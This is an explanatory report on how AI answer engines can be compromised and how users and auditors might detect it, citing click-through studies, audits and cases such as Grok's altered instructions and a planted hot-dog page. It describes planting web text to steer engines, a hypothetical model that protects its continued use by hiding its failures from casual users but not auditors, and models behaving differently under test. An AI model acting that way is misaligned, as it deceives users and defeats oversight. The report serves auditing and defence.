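# Finding information by other routes when an AI answer engine is compromised

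## Answer engines, how they can be compromised, and the routes around them

An answer engine replies to a question with text written by a language model, usually after retrieving web pages, whereas a search engine returns a list of links. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity are answer engines. So are two features of Google's search site: the AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational search that replaces the usual results page with AI text. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as systems that cite web sources for their claims, but the wider definition fits these products better because many of their replies cite nothing.

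An answer engine is a gatekeeper, like an editor, a librarian or a search engine, because it controls which information reaches the person looking for it. It is compromised when its replies are systematically slanted, incomplete or false in a way that serves someone's or something's interest, whatever the cause. Ordinary mistakes don't count, since they serve nobody. The harm a compromised engine does depends largely on whether its users have another channel and use it. A channel is the whole route by which information gets from its source to a person's eyes or ears, including every device and company in between.

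### How many people use them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, a count it does not limit to ChatGPT. Earlier in the year, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users and that use of its search function had nearly tripled in twelve months. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on October 28 that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July.

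These figures shouldn't be added together, because the audiences overlap and some counts are weekly while others are monthly. Also, not every prompt is a search for facts on the web. The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb estimated that only 6.8% of ChatGPT queries from US desktop computers produced an answer with citations in May 2026 (reported by Shopifreaks, 2026).

People get Google's AI Overviews without asking for them. In March 2025 Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches it studied. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the share with AI Overviews was about 43% according to Similarweb and about 48% according to Semrush, a marketing-software company. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share, 51.5%, as early as December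 2025 on 5,000 queries typed by real users, so the figure depends a good deal on whose searches are sampled. It depends even more on the subject. In the paper's tests, an Overview appeared for 17.4% of shopping keywords and 8.1% of trending topics, but for 93.8% of political queries. If Overviews on politics were slanted, people would therefore see one nearly every time they searched for a political topic.

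### From question to answer

When someone asks ChatGPT whether a home internet provider is reliable, the model first rewrites the question into one or more search queries of its own. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's web replies between March and July 2026. They put 80 questions in English and Chinese to the main versions twenty times each. GPT-5.5 in its quick "Instant" mode ran an average of 1.45 queries per reply. GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode, tested on a smaller set of questions, averaged nearly twelve over about three rounds, and more than half of its later queries were restricted to a named website. GPT-5.5 never searched for the user's exact words, and when the question was in Chinese, about 70% of its replies were based only on English queries.

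The queries go to an index, the stored, searchable copy of web pages that a search engine draws its results from. GPT-5.5 Instant received about 23 main candidate pages per reply. According to Google's guide for website owners, its AI features use the ordinary Google Search index and ranking systems.

Answer engines often work with passages rather than whole pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes a test system, built for experiments, that reproduces this process. The system splits each page into passages and scores them by the words they share with the query. A separate model then reads the query together with each passage and reorders the best candidates.

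The language model now receives the surviving text, the question and a set of standing instructions, and it writes the answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reproduces a typical set from research on these systems, which tells the model to use only the supplied search results, keep "an unbiased and journalistic tone" and follow every sentence with a citation. Commercial engines also draw on what the model learned in training. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days and found that 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page.

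Citations complete the reply. GPT-5.5 Instant cited six or seven pages on average, and when Chen and Koudas replayed their questions they found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. But a reader cannot count on having citations to follow. In their larger collection, on US home internet, 31% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of Perplexity's came without any. (They queried both through the programming interface, with small models, so the apps may do better.)

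A page of links leaves more of this work to the reader. The search engine ranks pages, roughly ten according to *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), and the reader chooses which to open and puts the answer together, as Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* describes. Ranking is a form of gatekeeping, and people have gamed rankings for as long as search engines have existed, but the reader still sees rival pages side by side, each under its publisher's name. With an answer engine, a slant can enter through the rewritten query, the list of candidates, the choice of passages or the wording, and the reader normally sees only the wording and any citations.

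An answer engine's replies also vary when nobody has tampered with it. Over twenty runs of the same question, 44.5% of the candidate pages that GPT-5.5 retrieved appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in fourteen or more. Different answers to the same question are therefore weak evidence that someone is steering the engine.

### Three causes of compromise

Outsiders can plant material that the engine retrieves. A seller might add text to a product page, meant for the model rather than shoppers, so that the engine ranks the product higher in its recommendations. Chen and Koudas cite experiments in which injected text had this effect on conversational search engines. The attacker needs no access to the company that runs the engine, but getting the engine to find the page is harder. Among pages of the same website, retrieval by ChatGPT's search explained 32% of the variation in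 citations, while the properties of the pages themselves explained 2.8%. A page whose best paragraph matched people's questions one standard deviation more closely drew 15.5% more citations. An industry called generative engine optimization already sells such help to businesses, and a propagandist can buy it too. But Chen and Koudas also mention a benchmark in which most techniques for rewriting pages had no effect or backfired.

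An operator, or an insider with the right access, can instruct the engine, most obviously through its standing instructions. One more sentence in the template quoted above, telling the model to leave out results critical of a particular company, would slant every relevant answer without users seeing the instruction. That example is hypothetical, but the commercial motive is clear. OpenAI's advertising trial reached an annual rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. However, a slant in the operator's favor does not prove that anyone gave an instruction. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products retrieved pages from Google-owned sites significantly more often than its ordinary search did. That pattern could come from a deliberate preference or from a retrieval system that happened to suit YouTube.

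The model itself may pursue aims that its makers did not intend, and adapt its answers to the person asking. For example, a model might come out of training with a tendency to protect its own continued use. It could play down reports of its failures when a casual user asks about them, but give a full account to anyone whose questions sound like an auditor's. The closest effect that Chen and Koudas measured is far milder. When they gave models products with identical facts under different brand names, the names alone changed the ranking. Nobody had ordered that preference; it came from the models' existing beliefs about the brands. But a preference for familiar brands is not an aim, and the experiments varied the products and sources, not the person asking. If a model did adapt its answers to the person asking, a compromise would be much harder to deal with, because the people best placed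 to catch the false answer would never receive it.

### Three extents

A compromise can affect one product, all of one company's products, or several companies at once. If it affects only the Gemini app, users can still check its answers against Google's ordinary search results. If it affects everything Google runs, the app, AI Mode, the AI Overview and the links below it all fail together, so a user who scrolls past the Overview to the links is still relying on a compromised product. If it affects several companies, switching from Gemini to ChatGPT may not help either.

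Each cause spreads differently. An instruction normally stays within the company that gave it. Any engine may pick up text planted on the open web. A model's unintended aims carry over to every product that uses the model. Google, for example, builds both the Gemini app and its AI Overviews on Gemini models.

Grossman and colleagues put the same queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the sources using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarity was 0.18 between Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Overviews and Gemini. This low overlap is surprising, given that Google describes its AI features as rooted in its ordinary ranking systems. It is also mildly reassuring, because a single planted page cited in an Overview will often be missing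 from the links below. But someone who plants hundreds of pages can expect to hit several lists, and low overlap doesn't protect against a fault in the engine's instructions or model. Different pages can also repeat the same claim, and *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that engines drawing on quite different sources often covered similar ground.

### The probability of a correction

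Four things have to happen before another channel corrects a person who has received a distorted answer. The person has to look elsewhere, reach a channel that works, find that it does not repeat the distortion, and then believe it over the engine. The correction probability is the product of the four:

correction probability = s × r × (1 − c) × j

The chance that the user looks elsewhere is s, and the chance of reaching a working channel is r. The shared-error rate, c, is the chance that this second channel repeats the first channel's distortion, so 1 − c is the chance that it does not. The last factor, j, is the chance that the user then believes the right source.

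To illustrate with invented numbers, if one user in five looks elsewhere (s = 0.2), nine in ten of those reach a working channel (r = 0.9), that channel repeats the distortion three times in ten (c = 0.3), and six in ten of the people who see the right information believe it (j = 0.6), then about one user in thirteen ends up corrected (0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 ≈ 0.076).

Because the factors multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them. In the example, a perfectly reliable network of alternatives (r = 1) would raise the correction probability only from 0.076 to 0.084, while doubling the share of people who look elsewhere would double that probability, to 0.15. If c were 0.9, as might happen if the second channel drew on the same corrupted source, about one person in 93 would get a correction.

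Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. So j should be the rate of belief among people who went looking, found a working channel and saw the right information there. Those people may have been suspicious from the start, in which case a survey of the general public would put j too low. The first factor, s, is conditional on the person having received a distorted answer, and a model that adapts to its audience does the most damage here. Suppose it gives accurate answers to habitual checkers and distorted ones only to people who look elsewhere one time in twenty. Then s falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the correction probability falls to about 0.019, or one in 53, even though every alternative channel works as well as before.

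The formula describes a single check of one other channel. Two channels that each repeat the distortion 30% of the time will both repeat it only 9% of the time if their errors are independent. If both draw on the same index, the figure may stay close to 30%, so checking the second channel adds much less than it appears to. The formula also leaves out corrections that people come across without looking for them, such as a remark from a colleague or an item on the evening news.

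Five kinds of route could supply the second channel, and their weak points differ:

- Ordinary web search is the quickest to reach, but it may share an index, a ranking system and an owner with the engine in doubt.
- Going directly to a publisher, a reference work or an official record cuts out the search company, provided the user knows where to go.
- Other people, whether in person or on social networks, can supply knowledge that never passed through the engine, unless they got it there themselves.
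- Offline material such as printed books, broadcasts and stored copies of websites is harder to alter after the fact, and it goes out of date.
- A local model is an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, running on the user's own machine. No company can change it from a distance, but it may have learned the same errors as a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers.

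AI assistants built into browsers and operating systems can come between the reader and the source on several of these routes. A person may type in a publisher's address, arrive at the right page and still read a summary written by the assistant. The information has then passed through the company behind the assistant as well as the publisher.

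## Whether users notice that an answer needs checking

People who get a distorted answer seldom look elsewhere unless they doubt it or are in the habit of checking, and some distortions raise fewer doubts than others. A false statement conflicts with a record that the reader could find. A slanted selection contains only true statements, chosen to favor one side. An answer can also omit a fact that would have changed the reader's mind, even if everything it does say is true.

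Suppose someone asks an answer engine whether a home internet provider is reliable. The imaginary provider had eleven outages last year, delivers the speeds it advertises, and was fined by the regulator in March for hiding outages from customers.

- **False statement.** The engine reports two outages and links to the regulator's outage table. A reader who opens the table sees eleven. The link exposes the error, as long as it leads to an honest page.
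- **Slanted selection.** The engine dwells on the speeds and the friendly installers, and cites a magazine review. The second half of the review is about outages, so a reader who opens it and keeps reading may notice the slant. If the engine cited only flattering pages, there is nothing to notice.
- **Omission.** The engine gives the right number of outages and the right speeds but leaves out the fine. Every statement matches its source. The reader can open every link and find nothing wrong, because the page that records the fine isn't among them.

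A cited page might mention the fine, but otherwise finding it takes a separate search, preferably one for complaints or penalties. Few people would run that search after an answer whose links all checked out, and checking the links may even leave them more confident. The chance that a user looks elsewhere, s, therefore covers both following the engine's own links and going to a source the engine did not choose, but only the second helps much when the answer omits something.

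### How often people open the sources

The fullest record of ordinary behavior is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026). They studied 900 US adults who let researchers log their web browsing throughout March 2025, and classified what people did after each of 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits when the page had an AI Overview, against 15% when it had none. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without.

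Google tends to show Overviews for longer queries and for questions, which might attract fewer clicks even without an Overview. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the query's length and form and each panelist's habits, and an Overview was still associated with roughly half the odds of a click. Showing that Overviews cause the drop would require an experiment that removes them for randomly chosen users.

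The classification also has limitations. The team collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the original searches, so some pages will have differed from what the panelist saw. It recorded at most three cited sources per Overview. It also counted a session as over once the person had left the browser for five seconds, so someone who turned to ask a colleague or opened a newspaper's app would count as having stopped.

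Neither click rate measures s directly. By subtraction, about 65% of visits to pages with an Overview led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't on the page, and some of those moves must have been checks. On the other hand, many people who clicked a result were shopping or logging in to something. The panel does show that hardly anyone used the cited links, which are the easiest way to expose a false statement. The figures are more than a year and a half old. Overviews have since become more than twice as common, and people may have grown more trusting of them or more wary.

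Users of chat systems also seem to consult references rarely. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked twelve undergraduates to put questions to nine systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and to judge the accuracy of each answer. Nobody told the students to look at the references or to ignore them. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every system, and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Yet average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and it stayed high even for systems with poor references, such as Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated least accurate.

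Twelve students are far too few to reliably estimate how often people open references. But the study probably overstates how often they do so in daily life, because the students were explicitly told to judge accuracy and ordinary users are not.

### What people say they do

People describe themselves as much more careful than this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US respondents by researchers at Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertising. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply to an open question about whether they check its output, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% said they always do.

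Respondents meant different things by "checking", though. Some reread the text for grammar or tone, or checked that it fitted the request. Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources. They had no list of methods to prompt them, so some people who do compare sources will have left it out. The 25% is therefore best read as a low estimate of how many people consult other sources, and the 75% as covering a broader range of checks.

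About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. A reader with that habit might well catch an engine that put a provider's outages at minus three, but would have no reason to suspect that the fine was missing. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for suspicious output may skip verification when the errors are hard to detect.

Surveys about clicking through have covered more people and more countries for news than for any other subject. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, although only 1% of people call AI their main source.

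The Reuters Institute has published two click-through rates for chatbots, 42% and 4%, which differ because they have different denominators. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The 4%, from the chapter on chatbots, is the share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked the question, including those who never use a chatbot for news. In those markets 9% use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, so both figures describe the same behavior. Only the 42% is relevant to s, which concerns people who have received an answer.

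Even so, 42% is probably too high for most uses of an answer engine. The figure is self-reported, and the institute cautions that faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer can distort such replies. The people it covers are also unusually keen on news, with 38% in the institute's most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents. Among people who get news through search engines, the figure comparable to the 42% is 44%, so the survey gives no sign that getting a written answer makes news users much more vigilant than getting a list of links. However, chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or social media users to say they do so to verify the story or learn about its source.

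A third of chatbot news users (33%) ask the chatbot itself to assess how reliable a news source is. That may work well if the engine is not compromised, but if it is, these users are relying on the system whose answers need checking.

### Whether people stop because they have their answer

Click rates may be low simply because users found the answer they needed. The Pew panel provides some support for this, since people who typed a question ended their sessions more often than others even when no Overview appeared. The Reuters Institute found that 51% of chatbot users who click through do so for more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users, perhaps because the chatbot's answer was already detailed enough.

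Browsing logs can't show whether users stop searching because they have a good answer, since a well-informed user and a misled one both close the browser. But if a good answer is the reason they stop, they ought to check more often when the answer is bad. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that tests this. 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer to each already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, chosen at random for each participant. Participants could click a button to open Google results for the question or use any other site or chatbot, and they earned a bonus of ten pence for each question they answered correctly. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

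On any given question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one other page, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how often they checked. The odds that someone checked an answer against ordinary web pages were 1.02 times as high when the answer was correct as when it was wrong. The 95% interval, based on the standard error, is roughly 0.6 to 1.7, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference but not a strong tendency to check wrong answers more often. Correctness also had no detectable link to whether participants opened another AI tool or sent the chatbot a further message.

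So people may well stop because they feel they have their answer, but in this experiment they felt this about as often when the answer was false as when it was true. The false answers were plausible, because for each question the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer from search results, such as Asian elephants for the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror (it was bottlenose dolphins). Blatant errors would presumably have led more people to use the search button, but anyone distorting an engine on purpose has good reason to keep the distortion plausible. The experiment did not cover slanted selections or omissions. Omissions probably don't prompt more checking than false statements, since they give the reader less to react to.

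### Habitual checkers and people who never check

Checking varied mainly from person to person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. If everyone had had the same 55% chance of doing so on each question, about two people would have checked none of the six and five or six would have checked them all. Asked afterwards how they decided, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions, but there was little sign of this in the logs, except that people opened ordinary pages somewhat more often when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

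Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor Yazan and colleagues measured. Participants with high trust were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The researchers measured trust after the task, so part of the link may exist because participants who caught the chatbot in an error then trusted it less. Prior belief probably matters too. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Elsweiler and colleagues (2025) in which people failed to check results that confirmed what they already thought, which suggests that users would be especially unlikely to check an answer slanted toward their own views.

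This split changes what a given value of s means over time. If every user had a 20% chance of checking each answer, independently, then about 89% of users would have looked elsewhere at least once after ten distorted answers. Under a split like the one in the experiment, around a third would never look elsewhere, however long the distortion went on. Some habitual checkers would find the problem early, but this would help other users only if the checkers, or auditors and journalists, could warn them. The split would also help a model that adapts its answers to its audience, since people who check consistently would be easier to recognize than people who check at random.

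### How large s is

For a casual search, s is probably about 0.1, and it could be lower. In the Pew panel, 9% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on a result or a cited source. That figure includes many clicks that were not checks and leaves out some later searches that were. The data don't show how far these two errors offset each other.

The experiment's 0.62 to 0.64 is closer to an upper limit. Its participants were paid for accuracy, had a search button beside each answer, and had to report after every question which option the chatbot had chosen, which could have made them wary. They were also willing to install tracking software, a requirement that led most people who started the survey to abandon it. Ordinary users might come nearer to that level when deciding about medicine or money, although none of these studies measured this.

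If the other invented values from the earlier illustration stay the same, about one user in 26 is corrected when s = 0.1, and nearly one in four when s = 0.63. Telling people to check everything would not achieve the higher rate, because they don't have time. Joko and colleagues (2025) found that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

When people do check, they mostly run their own searches instead of opening the links they were given. In the experiment, pages that the chatbot had supplied made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. This makes citations less useful as a safeguard, but it helps with omissions, because a fresh search can reach a page that the engine left out.

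### When checking does not correct

Looking elsewhere helps only if the person comes away with the right answer. In the same experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. This evidence is limited because participants chose when to search. If they searched most on the questions they found hardest, that would hide a real benefit. Kim and colleagues (2024), in a medical question-answering experiment that Yazan and colleagues summarize, did find that web search reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, though people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

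One possible reason searching failed is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources disagree. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer about elephants could easily land on a page that also credited elephants. The researchers think that many people, having started from the chatbot's answer, accepted a single agreeing source as confirmation. In the formula, this is partly a high shared-error rate, c, and partly a low j, the chance of believing the right source after seeing it. The two cannot be separated because the researchers logged which pages people opened but not what they read there.

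Half the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not change whether people checked, but roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of those held it against the chatbot. An operator who wanted users to accept a distorted answer even after checking it could therefore make the engine friendlier with little effort.

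Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting a second AI tool because participants who visited more AI pages were more accurate overall, but their results don't fully support this advice. Individual participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so people who habitually consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task. When the chatbot was wrong, the number of AI pages opened had no detectable link to accuracy.

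Searching can even make people more likely to believe false claims. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on whether people could identify false news. Yazan and colleagues report that searching online raised the probability that participants rated a false or misleading article as true by 18% to 22%. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. The experiments used news articles rather than replies from an answer engine, but a user who doubts an engine's answer faces a similar task, checking a claim by searching through an unknown mixture of good and bad pages.

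The result suggests that j may be low. Surveys asking which sources people trust could miss this, because people can trust good sources in general and still be persuaded by whatever their search turns up. The result also shows that the formula is incomplete, because it includes the people a second channel corrects but not those it misleads. Suppose 100 people check a false answer, of whom 60 had believed it and 40 had doubted it. If searching corrects 15 of the believers but convinces 10 of the doubters, the formula gives 15 corrections, although the number of people who believe the falsehood has fallen by only five. Doubt is one reason people search, so doubters are probably overrepresented among those who do, and the loss could be large wherever the falsehood has already spread across the web.

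## How outside testers detect manipulation and warn others

Most users of an answer engine don't need to check it if a few people do and can warn the rest. A published warning can reach someone who never doubted the engine, so it helps even though few users check answers themselves. But the testers have to receive the distorted answers, recognize them as distorted, and warn people through the press or social networks while the distortion is still going on.

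### How an audit works

An audit is a planned test by people outside the company. The testers choose their questions in advance, so they can't pick out only the embarrassing answers afterwards, and put each question to the engine many times. Because replies vary from run to run, a missing fact needs explaining when nearly all of them omit it, not just one. Testers also save every answer with its links, date and account, since the company may change the product before anyone can repeat the test.

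Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an audit of this kind. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the replies to 22 questions against their own benchmark answers. Without trusted benchmarks, testers can see that an engine has changed its answer but not which version is right. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

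Testers also need to vary the account, the place and the device. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the web and app versions of four Chinese platforms with 614 queries, each run three times. Only about half the source websites overlapped between a platform's two versions, so an audit of the web version could easily miss what app users see.

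Comparing engines helps to locate a fault. If only Gemini omits a fine against a company, the cause probably lies with Google, but if every engine omits it, the cause is more likely to be the web pages they draw on. Testers can't assume that ordinary search results are a reliable reference. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

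### How many questions it takes

Suppose an engine manipulates a fraction f of its answers, and testers recognize every manipulated answer they receive. Each query returns a clean answer with probability 1 − f, so n independent queries all return clean answers with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one manipulated answer, that probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

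If f is 10%, testers need 29 queries. If f is 1%, they need 299, and if it is 0.1%, they need 2,995. For small f, the number is close to 3/f, so a manipulation that is a tenth as common takes about ten times as many queries to find. Software can easily send 2,995 queries, although reading the answers takes longer.

Testers won't recognize every case. If they recognize half, the number rises to 5,990, and half may be optimistic for omissions.

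The assumption of independence can fail much more badly. Manipulation usually concerns a particular subject, so an engine that distorts its answer to a question once will probably do so on most runs. If an engine always distorts its answers to one question in a thousand and never distorts the others, testers who ask 30 randomly chosen questions a hundred times each will collect 3,000 answers but have only about a 3% chance of including a distorted question. Testers need many different questions to find a suspicious answer, and repeated runs to check whether it is stable.

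Testers also have to tell manipulation from ordinary error, which is far more common. If one answer in five contains a serious ordinary mistake and one in a thousand is manipulated, 2,995 answers will include about 600 with ordinary mistakes and three that were manipulated. The direction of the errors may help testers tell the two apart. If innocent mistakes about two rival companies were equally likely to favor either, fifteen or more out of twenty would favor the same company only about 4% of the time. But innocent mistakes can also mostly favor one company, for instance when many of them come from the same outdated page.

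### What the main audits found

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. 271 journalists rated the 2,709 usable replies without knowing which assistant had written them.

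They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of replies), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the rates for the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

The study measured errors, whatever their cause, and would probably have missed a narrow manipulation. Its questions covered major world news that the broadcasters had already reported. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks during the test. The assistants could therefore read material that may be unavailable to them when ordinary users ask questions. The raters worked for the organizations whose reporting was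 involved, which could have made them stricter about some faults than other readers would be.

The audit was also slow. The broadcasters collected the replies between May 24 and June 10, 2025, and published in late October, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. An engine producing a hypothetical 100,000 manipulated answers a day would have produced about 13 million between the end of collection and publication. Error rates can also change quickly. In the BBC's own tests, the share of replies with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. The EBU and BBC do not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still gave the 45% figure.

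Auditors who compare engines need to know how much the engines differ when nobody has interfered. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and listed the 100 websites that each cited most. The list for "Search GPT", OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search, had a Jaccard similarity of 25% with the list for ordinary Google results, which means the two lists shared 40 websites. Its similarity with the list for Google's AI Overviews was 24%. The two Google lists were much closer to each other, at 68%.

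That 68% is compatible with the similarity of 0.18 that Grossman and colleagues found between Overviews and ordinary results, because Huang and colleagues pooled all their queries and compared the most-cited websites. Two systems can both rely heavily on Wikipedia overall and still cite different sources for any given question.

*Answer Bubbles* also found slants that could look like manipulation. The AI summaries gave too little weight to negatively framed sources, even ones they cited. To show manipulation, an auditor would therefore have to find that an engine plays down criticism of one company more than criticism of others. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer in Search GPT's answers than in the same model's answers without search, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews, so readers have fewer reasons to doubt what they read. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini through its API and queried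 Google from one location in Illinois, so the figures may not hold for the ChatGPT app or for users elsewhere.

The pages an answer engine cites may be written by a language model. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) entered 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and AI-written pages aren't necessarily false. Still, it shows that the engines don't reliably filter such pages out, which helps anyone who wants to plant a claim on hundreds of pages cheaply. Agreement among an answer's sources is therefore weaker evidence, since several may be machine-written copies of one claim.

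### Answers that testers never see

Personalized answers can defeat an audit of any size if it uses only one account. Suppose an engine distorts 2% of its answers, but only for the 5% of users it judges least likely to check, so that f, the overall share of distorted answers, is still 0.1%. A tester with one randomly assigned account has a 95% chance of being outside the targeted group, and would then find nothing no matter how many queries they ran. Using 2,995 accounts for one query each would restore the 95% chance of detection. Using 62 accounts for 149 queries each would also restore it, but would take 9,238 queries in total.

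Both solutions assume that the engine treats test accounts like any others. A new account that asks 149 unconnected questions and never follows up doesn't look much like an ordinary user's. Testers could instead ask real users to share the answers they receive, then ask the same questions from a new account and compare the results. Volunteers would have to give up some privacy, which put off most recruits in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Those who do volunteer may be unusually careful people, whom the engine would not target.

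Manipulation limited to rare questions is hard to find by random sampling. If questions about one company make up a millionth of all queries, testers would need about three million random queries to find a distortion that affects only that company, but someone who already suspects it could find it in a few minutes. People who know the subject, such as competitors, regulators and dissatisfied customers, are therefore the most likely to find such manipulation. General auditors often lack that knowledge. Allaham and Diakopoulos kept only 432 of 1,325 candidate queries on politics and health, dropping those that weren't relevant to the United States, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge sources about other regions.

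A model might also recognize a test and answer accurately during it. Audits contain many clues, such as Full Fact's daily repetition or the EBU's standard opening request. An operator could get a similar result by exempting a published list of questions from the manipulation. Testers can keep some questions secret, reword them and mix them with everyday requests. If the model still recognizes the tests, more queries won't help, because they will all measure how it behaves under test.

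### How real cases came to light

In 2025, users quickly spotted evidence of two changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users who asked Grok about the biggest spreaders of misinformation saw, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and users on the social network X noticed the same day. A day later, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the instructions and monitor replies around the clock. Outsiders can read the published instructions but can't confirm that Grok is running on them.

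Both changes were clumsy. Grok displayed the February instruction to users, and in May its replies were public, so many people could see it raise the same strange subject under unrelated posts. An instruction to omit one company's fines from private chats would have neither giveaway. The cases that become public are probably the easiest to find, so we can't infer much from them about how long a careful manipulation would go undetected.

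The best-known planted page of 2026 came to light through Thomas Germain, the BBC technology reporter who wrote it, rather than through testers. He had heard from Lily Ray, a search-optimization expert, that companies were influencing AI answers with posts on their own websites. He then wrote a page on his personal site naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The subject made this easier because, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, search interest in it was flat, so he had little competition.

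Exposing the trick may have strengthened the false claim. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival page, the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, even though the BBC article called it untrue. During the interview, the host searched Google for another claim Germain had made up, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and the AI Overview described the officers as real.

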